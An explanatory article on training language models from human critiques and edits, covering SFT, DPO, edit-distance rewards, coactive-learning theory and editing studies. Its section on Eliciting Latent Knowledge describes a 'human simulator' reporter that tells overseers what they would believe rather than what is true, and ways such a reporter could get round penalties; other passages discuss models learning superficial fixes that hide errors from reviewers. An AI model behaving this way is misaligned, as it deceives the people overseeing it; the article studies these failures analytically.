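# Failure modes when training on human critiques and revisions

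## How critiques and edits become training data

Language models first learn to write by predicting text, most of which people wrote for other purposes. Developers then train the model further to make its answers useful. Much of the data for this stage, called post-training, comes from people. A person can write an ideal answer for the model to imitate, or read two answers and mark the better one. A person can also read the model's answer (the draft) and either comment on it in ordinary language (a critique) or rewrite it (a revision). Developers train on the result, assuming that the revised text is close to what the model should have written. How far that assumption holds depends on how people edit and how the training uses their edits.

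### The record

A complete record has four parts: the prompt, the draft, the critique and the revision. Many datasets hold only some of them.

Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a long report. A perfect summary would score 10 for quality, and the draft scores 3. It loses 1 point for a clumsy opening, 2 for a wrong date that anyone can spot, and 4 for getting the report's conclusion wrong, a mistake that can be found only by checking the appendix. The reviewer (the person who writes the critique or the revision) points out the clumsy opening and the wrong date and fixes both, but never opens the appendix, so the revision scores 6.

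A critique or edit can show a developer which sentence was at fault, which a score of 3 out of 10 cannot. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, describe written feedback as more informative than a score and less costly to collect than a full demonstration. For example, a person can fix two sentences of a summary in minutes, but would have to read the report to write the summary from scratch.

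Sometimes the record costs nothing, because people who use writing and coding assistants correct the drafts anyway to get the email or program they need. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) contrast these users with hired annotators, who must be paid and whose labels usually need checking. They also argue that users make reasonably good edits because they have a stake in the result. That seems only half right. A user with an email to send fixes what would embarrass them today and stops when the text is good enough, and Misra and colleagues acknowledge that an edit may improve a draft only partly.

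In 2024 the newsletter Interconnects reviewed how Meta and others trained their models. It described human preference data as the only human part left in the new recipe, because models had become better than people at writing most demonstrations. It guessed, partly from rumour, that Meta had spent 10 to 20 million dollars or more on such data. If people now seldom write demonstrations from scratch, editing is one of the few ways their own words still enter the training text.

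Developers can use the record in four main ways, which differ in how much of the reviewer's language they keep. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), describes a range from training with the whole critique in view to reducing a judgement to a single number.

### Imitating the revision

The plainest use is supervised fine-tuning (SFT): training a model to raise the probability of given target texts, here the revisions. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these along a text gives the probability of the whole. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y'$ for the revision and $\pi(y' \mid x)$ for the probability that the model $\pi$ assigns to the revision. With $n$ records, SFT looks for the model that maximises

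$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i).$$

The training program goes through each revision token by token and adjusts the model to make each token more likely after the ones before it. The formula for this adjustment doesn't include the draft or the critique, so the program treats words the reviewer wrote the same as words the reviewer left unchanged. In the example, both the corrected date and the wrong conclusion become more likely.

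A critique can still help before training, by leading to a better revision. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) took this approach, with people writing the critiques and a model writing the revisions. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had the model, rather than a person, criticise its responses and then revise them under a list of written principles, and they fine-tuned a model on the results.

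Song and colleagues use a more elaborate version in which the model answers, a critic comments, and the model tries again after seeing the comment. Training then adjusts the probability of the second answer given the prompt alone, because a user who wants a good first answer has no critic. The size and direction of the adjustment depend on how the second answer's score compares with the average score of first attempts, so bad revisions become less likely.

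On logic puzzles about who is lying, this method raised a small model's accuracy from 6% to 80%. Training on scores alone reached 37%, and letting the model practise with critiques, but without the step that applies the lesson to its first answer, reached only 35%. Results also got worse when the researchers replaced the critique with just "correct" or "incorrect", which is fairly direct evidence that the words in the critique matter. The gains on competition mathematics were much smaller (55% against 53% on one standard test). The conditions were also favourable, because the critic was a far larger model than the learner and the puzzles had checkable answers. Bad revisions therefore got bad scores, a check that the reviewer of a long report doesn't have.

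### Ranking the revision above the draft

A partly corrected draft may be a poor example for a model to imitate, but it is presumably still better than the original. A developer can record only that comparison as a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt with one marked as better.

The older way to use such pairs has two steps. First the developer trains a reward model, a second model that predicts a score $r(x,y)$ for any response $y$. Then comes reinforcement learning (RL): the model writes its own responses, the reward model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses likelier. The usual objective is to maximise

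$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT. The KL term measures how far the new model has drifted from it, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The best solution to the objective above gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Turn that around, and the reward equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains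 is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), which training tries to make as small as possible. Write $g(x,y)$ for the logarithm in that reward, which measures how much likelier a response has become than it was under the reference model. The loss is then

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,g(x_i,y'_i) - g(x_i,y_i)\,]\bigr).$$

Here $y$ is the draft, $y'$ the revision, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. DPO trains the model to favor the revision over the draft by a larger log-probability margin than the reference model does.

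Because the loss depends only on the gap, training can make the preferred response less likely, as D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Suppose the reference model gives the draft a log-probability of −200 and the revision −210, and after some training the figures are −215 and −212. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.24, even though the model is now less likely to write the revision than when it started.

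Meta collected human preferences and edits at industrial scale to train its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators compared two responses to each prompt, from two different models, and marked which they preferred and how strongly, on four levels. Meta then encouraged them to improve the preferred response by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback so it could revise the response itself. Part of the data therefore ranks three responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

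Meta trained its reward model on these rankings. It then used the reward model to select the best of typically 10 to 30 new responses to a prompt, and used the selected responses as SFT targets. An annotator's edit could therefore influence the final model without the model imitating the edited text. Meta also ran DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and added a small SFT-like term on the preferred responses, partly to keep their probability from falling.

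Keeping a revision close to its draft is a concern when the model imitates the revision, but it can help when the model learns from a ranking of the two. Two independent answers differ in dozens of ways that have nothing to do with quality, which makes it hard to isolate the difference that led to the preference. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore had a stronger model revise drafts as lightly as possible. (They read Meta's editing step as aimed more at widening the quality gap.) Light revision does not help with the appendix, though. The wrong conclusion is in both the draft and the revision, so a preference between them gives no information about it.

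### Counting the edits

A developer can also train only on how much a user changed a draft, measured by edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The penalty is zero if the user leaves the draft alone and large if the user rewrites it. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, studied writing assistants that infer a user's preferences from edits, and Misra and colleagues used their edit-distance measure as a penalty in RL.

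RL needs a cost for responses that nobody has edited yet. Misra and colleagues' answer is to fit a cost model $f$ to the existing records by minimising the squared error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i,y_i)-c_i\right)^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the edit distance between draft $y_i$ and its revision. The model then trains to write responses with a low predicted cost, again with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. They analysed this method mathematically but left it out of their experiments because it was hard to implement. Gao and colleagues left fine-tuning on edits to future work, so the idea has less behind it than imitation or ranking.

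The example suggests one reason for caution about edit distance. If the reviewer replaces twenty words in the opening and one word in the date, the edit distance is 21. Twenty of those edits address a fault worth 1 point, and one addresses a fault worth 2. The fault in the conclusion, worth 4, adds nothing to the edit distance.

### Training a critic or an editor

The record can train a second model instead of the one that wrote the draft. SFT produces a critic if the input is the draft and the target is the critique, and an editor if the input is the draft plus the critique and the target is the revision. *HelpSteer3* (2025) describes a system with both, in which one model drafts, another comments and a third rewrites. Tayal and colleagues report that using a dedicated critic consistently works better than the common practice of using one model for both writing and criticism.

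A critic can also supply the score for RL, but a model trained against an imperfect judge eventually finds responses that the judge rates highly and an expert does not. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) address this by collecting an expert's written feedback on the model's latest outputs, training the judge on it, running RL against that judge for a while, and then returning to the expert for more feedback.

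In their short-story task, a judge trained on the expert's full written assessments produced as much improvement as training directly on the expert's scores, with about a third as many expert assessments. A judge trained on a similar amount of data but only the scores failed within 200 training steps in every round. The "expert" was a strong language model, so the result shows that written reasons help when the reviewer is a more capable reader than the writer, which will not always be true of human reviewers of advanced models.

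Song and colleagues train the model that writes the answers to predict the critique as a side task. On the logic puzzles, this did even better than learning from revisions, scoring 88%. But a critic learns to flag the kinds of problems its teachers notice. If it were trained on many records like the example, it would become good at spotting slow openings and wrong dates but would miss conclusions that only an appendix contradicts.

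### Four ways the training can go wrong

*Anchoring* is an editor's tendency to stay close to the draft they are given. A reviewer editing a model's summary keeps its order, its emphasis and most of its sentences. Someone writing from scratch might have built the summary around a different finding, and might have read as far as the source document's appendix to find it. The revision is therefore a tidier version of the model's text and a poor guide to what a person would have written.

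Critiques and judgments may also *reward style over substance*. Fixing only the opening would raise the draft's score to 4, and fixing only the date would raise it to 5. A judge who prefers smoother text picks the version that scores 4, and a model trained on many such choices learns to polish its openings.

A *superficial fix* makes a response look corrected while the underlying error, or the tendency to make it, remains. If a reviewer corrects one date in a response, the model should learn to check dates against the source report. It could instead learn to omit dates or write "in recent years", and a reviewer looking for wrong dates would find none.

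The wrong conclusion is a *hidden error*, one that the reviewer cannot detect with the time, knowledge and tools available. It accounts for the entire gap between the revision's score of 6 and a perfect 10. Even if a careful, honest reviewer edited a thousand summaries this way, all of them would enter the training data with their conclusions unchecked.

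## Theory: what can be learned from partial corrections

A reviewer may improve a summary from 3 to 6 out of 10 and still not make it good. Theorists have asked whether a system can learn to write summaries that score 10 from many such partial improvements. Often it can, provided that reviewers keep closing part of whatever gap remains. The proofs show exactly where hidden errors violate this condition.

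### Learning from improvements

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied a system that answers requests round after round. In round $t$ the system receives a prompt $x_t$ and presents a response $y_t$, and the user hands back a better one, $y'_t$, which need not be the best possible response, $y^*_t$. The value of a response to the user is $U(x,y)$, a number the system never sees. In the summary example it would be the score out of 10. The system's regret is the gap in value between the best response and the one it presented, averaged over $T$ rounds:

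$$\mathrm{REG}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(U(x_t,y^*_t)-U(x_t,y_t)\bigr).$$

They call this setting coactive learning, and their main example was web search. Sixteen students used Google to answer ten questions, and the researchers moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list. Based on five assessors' relevance rankings, the new list was better than the original on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%. This held even for students who had unknowingly received Google's results in reverse order. So people's corrections tend to be improvements, at least where anyone can judge a result by reading it.

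How much the system can learn depends on the size of the improvements. Feedback is $\alpha$-informative if

$$U(x_t,y'_t)-U(x_t,y_t)\;\ge\;\alpha\,\bigl(U(x_t,y^*_t)-U(x_t,y_t)\bigr)-\xi_t .$$

Here $\alpha \in (0, 1]$ is the share of the gap that the edit closes, and the slack $\xi_t \ge 0$ allows for rounds in which the edit closes less than that share. In the example, the best summary scores 7 points above the draft and the reviewer's edit gains 3 of those points, so $\alpha = 3/7$ and $\xi_t = 0$.

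The learning method, called the preference perceptron, is simple. It describes each response by a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, its features, and assumes that the value of a response is a weighted sum of them, $w_*\cdot\phi(x,y)$, with weights $w_*$ that it has to discover. It starts with all weights at zero, presents whichever response scores highest under its current weights, and after each edit sets

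$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t,y'_t)-\phi(x_t,y_t).$$

If the revision has the correct date and the draft doesn't, the weight on correct dates goes up. A feature they share cancels out when the draft's features are subtracted from the revision's, so its weight doesn't change.

Write $\bar{\xi}$ for the average slack over the $T$ rounds. If no feature list is longer than $R$ (as a vector), then

$$\mathrm{REG}_T \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\bar{\xi}+\frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\sqrt{T}}\right).$$

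The proof first bounds the length of the learned weight vector. The system always presents the response that its current weights score highest, so the revision can't score higher under those weights, and each update adds at most $4R^2$ to the vector's squared length. After $T$ rounds its length is therefore at most $2R\sqrt{T}$. The dot product of the learned weights and the true weights $w_*$ equals the total value added by the user's edits. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so this total is at most $2R\sqrt{T}\,\lVert w_*\rVert$. By the $\alpha$ condition, it is also at least $\alpha$ times the total regret, minus the total slack. Rearranging and dividing by $\alpha T$ gives the bound.

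Intuitively, a user can't keep making large improvements forever, because the system learns from them, so the improvements must eventually get smaller. If every improvement is a fixed share of the remaining gap, the gap must shrink too.

Without slack, average regret goes to zero for any $\alpha$ above zero, so weak edits only slow learning. With $\alpha$ at 3/7, the bound is 7/3 as large as it would be for perfect corrections. Because the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, reaching the same guarantee takes about 5.4 times as many rounds. In a simulation on web-search rankings, regret was higher with $\alpha$ at 0.1 than at 1, but by much less than the tenfold increase in the bound, partly because the simulated users often improved the ranking more than the condition required.

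This result is encouraging for training on edits, but a language model is very different from a weighted sum of known features.

### When the edits stop

The condition requires the edit in every round to close a share of the remaining gap. The first edit in the example closes 3 points of 7. Suppose the system learns to write decent openings, so that its drafts now score 4. The reviewer fixes the date and raises the score to 6, closing 2 points of 6. Once the system has learned to get dates right as well, its drafts score 6 and the reviewer finds nothing to change. The draft and the revision then have the same features, so the update is zero and regret stays at 4 permanently.

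The bound allows for this. An empty edit gains nothing, so with a gap of 4 the slack must be at least $4\alpha$, and dividing the average slack by $\alpha$ gives the full 4, whatever $\alpha$ is. If only one report in ten has an appendix that contradicts its main text, the average that remains is 0.4. Shivaswamy and Joachims saw regret level off above zero in their experiments when the simulated users followed human relevance labels that no weighting of the features could reproduce. Their learner had too few features, whereas the reviewer in the example can't see the fault, but the slack term covers both cases.

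Expected regret still goes to zero if reviewers open the appendix only occasionally, because the bound on it requires feedback to meet the condition only on average over the user's behaviour. Suppose one reviewer in twenty checks the appendix and corrects the conclusion. The expected gain on a draft that scores 6 is then 0.2 points out of a possible 4, so $\alpha$ is 1/20. The number of rounds needed grows with $1/\alpha^2$, so learning takes 400 times as many rounds as with a reviewer who fixes everything. In this theory, errors that reviewers rarely catch are eventually corrected, but errors they never catch remain.

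All this assumes that the learner draws no conclusion from an unchanged draft. Dasgupta and Luby (2017), in *Learning from partial correction*, analysed a learner that does draw one. An expert looks at an answer with $c$ parts, such as a family tree of six animal species, and either accepts all of it or corrects one part that is wrong. The learner keeps only the hypotheses that agree with all the feedback so far. They proved that this learner reaches an error rate of $\epsilon$ within a number of rounds proportional to $c/\epsilon$ (times a logarithm of the number of hypotheses), even if the expert always corrects the least helpful mistake.

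Which mistake the expert corrects still affects how fast the learner improves. In one of their examples, the learner has to find a cutoff on a line, and the expert always corrects the most glaring error. Halving the error then takes $c/2$ rounds, while with random corrections the number of rounds doesn't grow with $c$. The most glaring errors are furthest from the true cutoff, so correcting them reveals little about the cases close to it. Reviewers who always correct the clumsy opening first may teach slowly for a similar reason.

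Acceptance is a bigger problem for the summary example, because when the expert accepts an answer, the learner records every part of it as true. If a reviewer accepts one summary with a wrong conclusion, the learner discards every hypothesis that gives the right conclusion, including the correct one, and no later feedback can bring it back. The coactive learner, by contrast, does not change after an empty edit. Developers who fine-tune a model on revisions make a similar assumption to the first learner's, that every word the reviewer left alone is correct.

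### What critiques add

Comments in ordinary language may help, because a reviewer can mention considerations that the system has no features for. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) adds such comments to coactive learning. The system still asks for improved versions of its drafts. When no set of weights can rank every revision above its draft, the system treats this as a sign of a missing feature and asks the user why the last revision was better. The answer, for example "I prefer indoor activities during winter", becomes a new feature with a starting weight of zero.

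Their regret bound is the one above, with an extra term added to the slack in each round. That term is

$$\eta_t=\sum_{i\ \text{not yet named}} w_{*,i}\,\bigl[\phi_i(y'_t)-\phi_i(y_t)\bigr],$$

the part of the edit's value that comes from features the user hasn't named yet. Naming the most important one removes the largest piece. In a simulation with 50 possible features, the system started with 2 and reached zero median loss after 41 rounds, by which time it had learned about 30. A system that had all 50 from the start needed 11 rounds. Systems with a fixed 80% of the features never got there, so a few well-chosen critiques were worth more than a long list that happened to miss something.

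For a hidden error, though, the formula gives zero, because the wrong conclusion is in both the draft and the revision and the difference in brackets vanishes. A user who explains why the revision is better has no reason to mention the error. Teso and colleagues also simulated their users, who knew the true value of every feature up to some noise. A human reviewer can criticise something without fixing it ("I haven't checked this against the appendix"), and such a comment would carry information that no edit does. Their method cannot use it, because it collects only explanations of differences between the two versions.

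### How far editing moves a text towards the best one

Coactive learning adjusts a handful of weights. Misra and colleagues analysed the three rules that developers apply to language models: imitating the revision, ranking it above the draft, and penalising edit distance. They start with a model of the user. Write $q(y' \mid x,y)$ for the probability that a user who receives the draft $y$ turns it into $y'$. The cost of a response, $c(x,y)$, is the edit distance it can be expected to cause. The target is the optimal model from the derivation of DPO, with edit cost as a negative reward:

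$$\pi_*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

They then make two assumptions about users. The first, which they call the balance equation, is

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_*(y'\mid x)}{\pi_*(y\mid x)} .$$

If the target model gives one summary three times the probability of another, users edit the less probable summary into the more probable one three times as often as the reverse. This also makes edits behave like the Bradley–Terry preferences that DPO assumes, with low edit cost corresponding to high reward.

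The other assumption is that whatever the draft, the user has at least some probability $\gamma_{\min}$ of writing the optimal response, meaning the one to which the target model gives the highest probability. From the two together follows a contraction lemma. Write $q\circ\pi$ for the distribution of texts that results when users edit the drafts of a model $\pi$, and measure distances by total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Then

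$$\lVert q\circ\pi-\pi_*\rVert\;\le\;(1-\gamma_{\min})\,\lVert \pi-\pi_*\rVert .$$

When drafts come from the target distribution, the balance equation makes edits from one text to another as frequent as edits in the reverse direction, so editing leaves the distribution unchanged. Whether users edit drafts from the model or from the target, at least a fraction $\gamma_{\min}$ of the edits end at the optimal response regardless of the draft. This shared fraction cancels when the two distributions of edited texts are compared, so only the remaining edits, at most a fraction $1-\gamma_{\min}$, can preserve any difference between the drafts.

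SFT on revisions learns to imitate $q\circ\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the edited drafts. Its distance from the target is therefore at most

$$\underbrace{\Delta_n}_{\text{shrinks as } 1/\sqrt{n}}+\;(1-\gamma_{\min})\,D(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\pi_*),$$

where $n$ is the number of records and $D$ is the average distance between the original model and the target. More data shrinks only $\Delta_n$. Suppose the original model is at distance 0.8. If users write the optimal response half the time, the other term is 0.4. If they do so one time in a hundred, it is 0.79, and a million more records make no difference to it.

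An anchored editor has a $\gamma_{\min}$ close to zero, because small changes to a draft will almost never produce a best summary that has a different structure. $\gamma_{\min}$ is a minimum over all possible drafts, so the worst draft determines it. Taken literally, it is tiny for any long text, since even a gifted editor won't produce one particular 300-word summary word for word. The bound then guarantees little more than that revisions are no further from the target than drafts. It is an upper limit, so SFT may do much better, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

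Collecting edits in repeated rounds helps more than collecting many at once. Misra and colleagues also analyse a scheme in which the developer trains on the edits, deploys the new model, collects edits of its drafts, and trains again. Apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the distance by $1-\gamma_{\min}$. Ten rounds therefore cut the distance about a thousandfold if $\gamma_{\min}$ is 0.5, but only by about 10% if it is 0.01.

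The bounds for DPO and RL contain no such permanent term and don't depend on $\gamma_{\min}$. With enough data, both methods can get arbitrarily close to the target, but the amount they need depends on other quantities. For DPO the main one is coverage, meaning whether the draft–revision pairs are varied enough to distinguish good models from bad ones everywhere it matters. For RL the amount depends on how often the original model already writes the kind of response the target would write, and on how complicated the cost function is. The RL result also assumes a cautious version of the method, which assigns each response the highest cost compatible with the data so that training doesn't favour responses just because their cost hasn't been measured. This highest cost is impractical to compute in general. The theory therefore favours SFT when users edit thoroughly or the original model is already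 close to the target, and DPO when users edit timidly but the pairs are varied.

### The target leaves hidden errors in

In all three bounds, the target is the model that causes little editing. For hidden errors, this choice of target matters more than anything in the bounds themselves. Suppose two summaries differ only in their conclusion, one right and one wrong, and the reviewer would edit neither. The exponential factor in the target is then the same for both, so the target keeps the original model's ratio between them. If the original model wrote the wrong conclusion nine times for every right one, so does the "optimal" model.

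Partial corrections can do harm. A reviewer who has read only the main text may find the right conclusion odd and change it. The corrections then penalize the right conclusion but not the wrong one, which moves the training target towards the wrong one.

In the theory, anchoring lowers $\gamma_{\min}$ and makes SFT stall before it reaches the target, whereas hidden errors are part of the target itself. If a reviewer reliably turned every draft into the same polished summary with the same wrong conclusion, $\gamma_{\min}$ could be close to 1, and SFT would then have its strongest guarantee of reaching a target that contains the error.

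### A test with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested SFT and DPO on summaries and emails. Each kind of source document came with hidden preferences, such as "structured, straight to the points, respectful", which the writing model had to infer from edits. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the drafts, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the user. A strong user edited for every preference. A weak user edited for only a few, picked at random each time, to represent a person who prefers to make small changes. The researchers collected 20,000 edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails from each kind of user, trained on them, and then measured how much a strong user edited the new model's responses. The figures are edit distance divided by draft length, averaged over three runs; lower is better.

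| Training | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and SFT losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, SFT behaved as the theory predicts. Training on strong users' edits cut the edit cost from 0.95 to 0.54, while training on weak users' edits cut it only to 0.93, though the weak-user figure varied a lot between runs. When a different model played the user at test time, SFT on weak users' edits did somewhat better, cutting the edit cost from 0.86 to 0.77. On emails, the kind of user made little difference.

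The DPO results are harder to interpret. DPO beat SFT on emails, and on summaries when weak users made the edits, which is consistent with a bound that doesn't contain $\gamma_{\min}$. But after training on strong users' edits of summaries, it did worse than no training, and the bound doesn't explain why better edits should hurt. A likely cause is that the DPO models tended to repeat text until they hit the length limit. The researchers had to trim the repetitions before scoring.

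Combining methods was safer than choosing one. Adding the SFT and DPO losses together gave by far the best summaries, but barely improved on the untrained model for emails with weak users. Another approach trained several models and used an algorithm to switch between them during use, favouring those whose responses had needed the least editing so far. Across the four settings, the largest shortfall from the best method was about 0.16 for the switching approach, almost the same for the combined loss, 0.58 for SFT and 0.87 for DPO.

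The experiment is a fair test of partial editing but provides little evidence about hidden errors. The preferences mostly concern style, such as bullet points or emojis. A weak user who skips a preference in one record may well edit for it in another, so every preference gets some corrections over thousands of records. The metric is edit cost, which a false statement raises only if the simulated user objects to it. Misra and colleagues leave a study with human users to future work.

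### What each rule does with an uncorrected error

The formulas show what happens to the wrong conclusion itself. Call it $e$, and suppose it comes at the end of the summary. Write $v$ for everything before it in the draft and $v'$ for everything before it in the revision. The log-probability of the revision splits into two parts:

$$\log\pi(y'\mid x)=\log\pi(v'\mid x)+\log\pi(e\mid x,v').$$

SFT raises this sum, so it directly increases the probability of the wrong conclusion. The effect over many records depends on where the drafts came from. Suppose the model reaches the wrong conclusion 70% of the time, and the developer samples the drafts at random from that same model. If reviewers never change conclusions, 70% of the revisions are also wrong, and a model that imitates them perfectly will still be wrong 70% of the time. But developers often generate drafts by taking the most likely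 token at every step, as Misra and colleagues did in their experiment. If the wrong conclusion is the most likely one, all the drafts may contain it, in which case SFT pushes the 70% towards 100%. When the drafts come from a different model, SFT moves the trained model's error rate towards that of the other model.

DPO subtracts the draft from the revision. The conclusion's contribution to the bracket in its loss is

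$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(e\mid x,v')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(e\mid x,v')}-\log\frac{\pi(e\mid x,v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(e\mid x,v)}\right].$$

If training changes the probability of the wrong conclusion by the same factor after either beginning, this is zero. The cancellation is exact for anything before the first edit, because the preceding text is identical in both versions, and approximate for anything after it. DPO therefore mostly has little effect on the probability of the error, though nearly identical pairs can cause other problems for DPO. Adding an SFT term, as Meta did for Llama 3 and the combined loss in the table does, makes training increase that probability again.

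Training on edit distance treats an uncorrected error as correct, since it adds nothing to the distance. A model that fits such records well will predict the same edit distance for a summary with the wrong conclusion as for one with the right conclusion, so RL using those predictions won't favor either.

If no reviewer corrects the wrong conclusion, none of the three rules makes it less likely. The rules differ when one reviewer in twenty corrects it. With randomly sampled drafts, the share of revisions with the wrong conclusion falls from 70% to 66.5%, and SFT can at best bring the model down to that rate. In DPO, the pairs with an unchanged conclusion contribute almost nothing, so they don't offset the few that correct it. Edit distance discourages the wrong conclusion only weakly, because a correction that changes 40 words adds an average of 2 to the penalty, compared with 20 for a clumsy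 opening that every reviewer rewrites. So a developer who expects reviewers to catch serious errors only occasionally has a reason to prefer ranking to imitation, if the practical problems with DPO are manageable.

### What is true and what the reviewer would accept

A model learns general rules from its training data, and more than one rule can fit the same corrections. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this problem with a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. The system can predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, including actions that would replace the diamond with a fake. The developers train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough that people are sure of the answer, and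 hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

Two very different reporters achieve the same loss in this training. The direct translator puts into words what the system has worked out about the diamond. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The person is right in every training case, so both reporters give the same answers. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading.

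A model trained on reviewed summaries could learn to state the conclusion that the whole report supports, or to state the conclusion that a reviewer who skips the appendix would accept. The two rules produce the same summaries when the appendix agrees with the main text. SFT, DPO and RL all compute their losses from the probabilities that the model gives to responses, so no amount of such data can separate rules that give the same probabilities on all of it. When the appendix contradicts the main text, the reviewer's verdict matches the second rule, so these records favour the wrong rule. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about their own setting, where the human simulator fits the data better as soon as the people who label it make a mistake.

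However, training favours some rules over others with the same loss, and the honest rule may be the more natural one to learn. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the system already has to understand what is happening in the vault, and reporting that seems to take less work than also simulating a human observer. A developer could encourage the honest rule by penalising complicated reporters.

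They answer that the translator can lose its advantage. The human simulator only has to be as complicated as human thinking, but the translator has to convert the system's own concepts into human ones, and it may need to become more complicated without any obvious limit as those concepts become more alien. If a system represents the world as atoms, even counting the people in a room takes a lot of translation. They had more hope for penalising computing time, because a translator can reuse conclusions the system has already reached, but they left the question open. Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict from what a human observer sees. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a simulator could get around this by picking at random among the situations that would fit the video.

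These counterexamples show that honest reporting can lose, but not that it usually does. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they counted any conceivable failure against a proposal. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge*, one participant objects to the inference that imperfect grading will produce a model that exploits the grader. The participant argues that training reinforces whatever computation produced a rewarded answer, and doesn't search all possible rules for the one that scores highest. A model that has learned from millions of documents that conclusions follow from evidence might keep reasoning that way, even if its reviewers check only some of the evidence.

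For the summary, simplicity may instead favor the rule that satisfies the reviewer, because a model that skips the appendix has less to read. Which rule a model learns is an empirical question, and experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a capable model learns from the labels of a less capable one, are a direct way to study it.

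## Studies of people editing machine drafts

In the theory, how well training on edits works depends on how much of the gap reviewers close and which errors they never correct. Researchers have studied both by giving machine drafts to doctors, paid annotators and ordinary writers and recording what they did with them.

### Why a draft comes back almost unchanged

Suppose a reviewer improves the opening of a machine-drafted summary and corrects the date, but leaves a wrong conclusion in place. The draft may have anchored them, so that they never considered a different structure. They may have trusted the model and checked too little, which is automation bias. Or they may have reasonably decided that the summary was good enough and another half hour of reading wasn't worth it. The recorded edits look the same in every case, but the remedies differ. Hiding the draft might prevent anchoring,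 while a reviewer who is saving effort needs more time or better pay.

Researchers can measure how much a draft influences its editor with a no-draft control, in which people also write without a draft and the results are compared. This doesn't show whether the influence is good, since a draft can be better than what its editor would have written. Researchers can also plant errors in drafts and count how many editors remove them. This shows which errors remain, but not why, since a doctor who overlooks an outdated vaccine rule in a draft might have written the same rule unaided.

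The strongest design has people do a task with a known answer, with and without the machine's suggestion. If they do worse with a wrong suggestion than with none, the suggestion caused the extra errors. Even then, it is hard to tell whether people trusted the suggestion too much or accepted it to save effort. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary what people gain by being careful, and none of the experiments below did so.

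### Whose style survives

Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, studied tasks where people want to sound like themselves, such as writing wedding vows and apology letters. Each of the 81 participants wrote some texts without a model's draft, as a control. For the others, they listed details to include, a model wrote a draft of about 150 words, and they edited it for at least two minutes. The researchers measured style with a second model, which converts a text into a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts by the same author.

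Hedges' $g$ measures differences in standard deviations, with 0.2 considered small and 0.8 large. Editing moved the texts towards the participants' own unaided style ($g = 0.55$) and away from the model's ($g = -0.41$). The edited texts were still much closer to the model's writing than to the participants' own ($g = -1.43$). They were also more like one another than texts people had written alone ($g = 1.42$). An edited text resembled another person's edited text more than it resembled its own editor's unaided writing.

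Participants didn't seem to notice. They rated their edited texts and the ones they had written alone as equally representative of their style, and 58 of the 81 said they would rather edit a draft in future. If they had knowingly accepted less representative texts to save effort, they would probably have rated the edited texts lower, although they did find writing alone somewhat more tiring.

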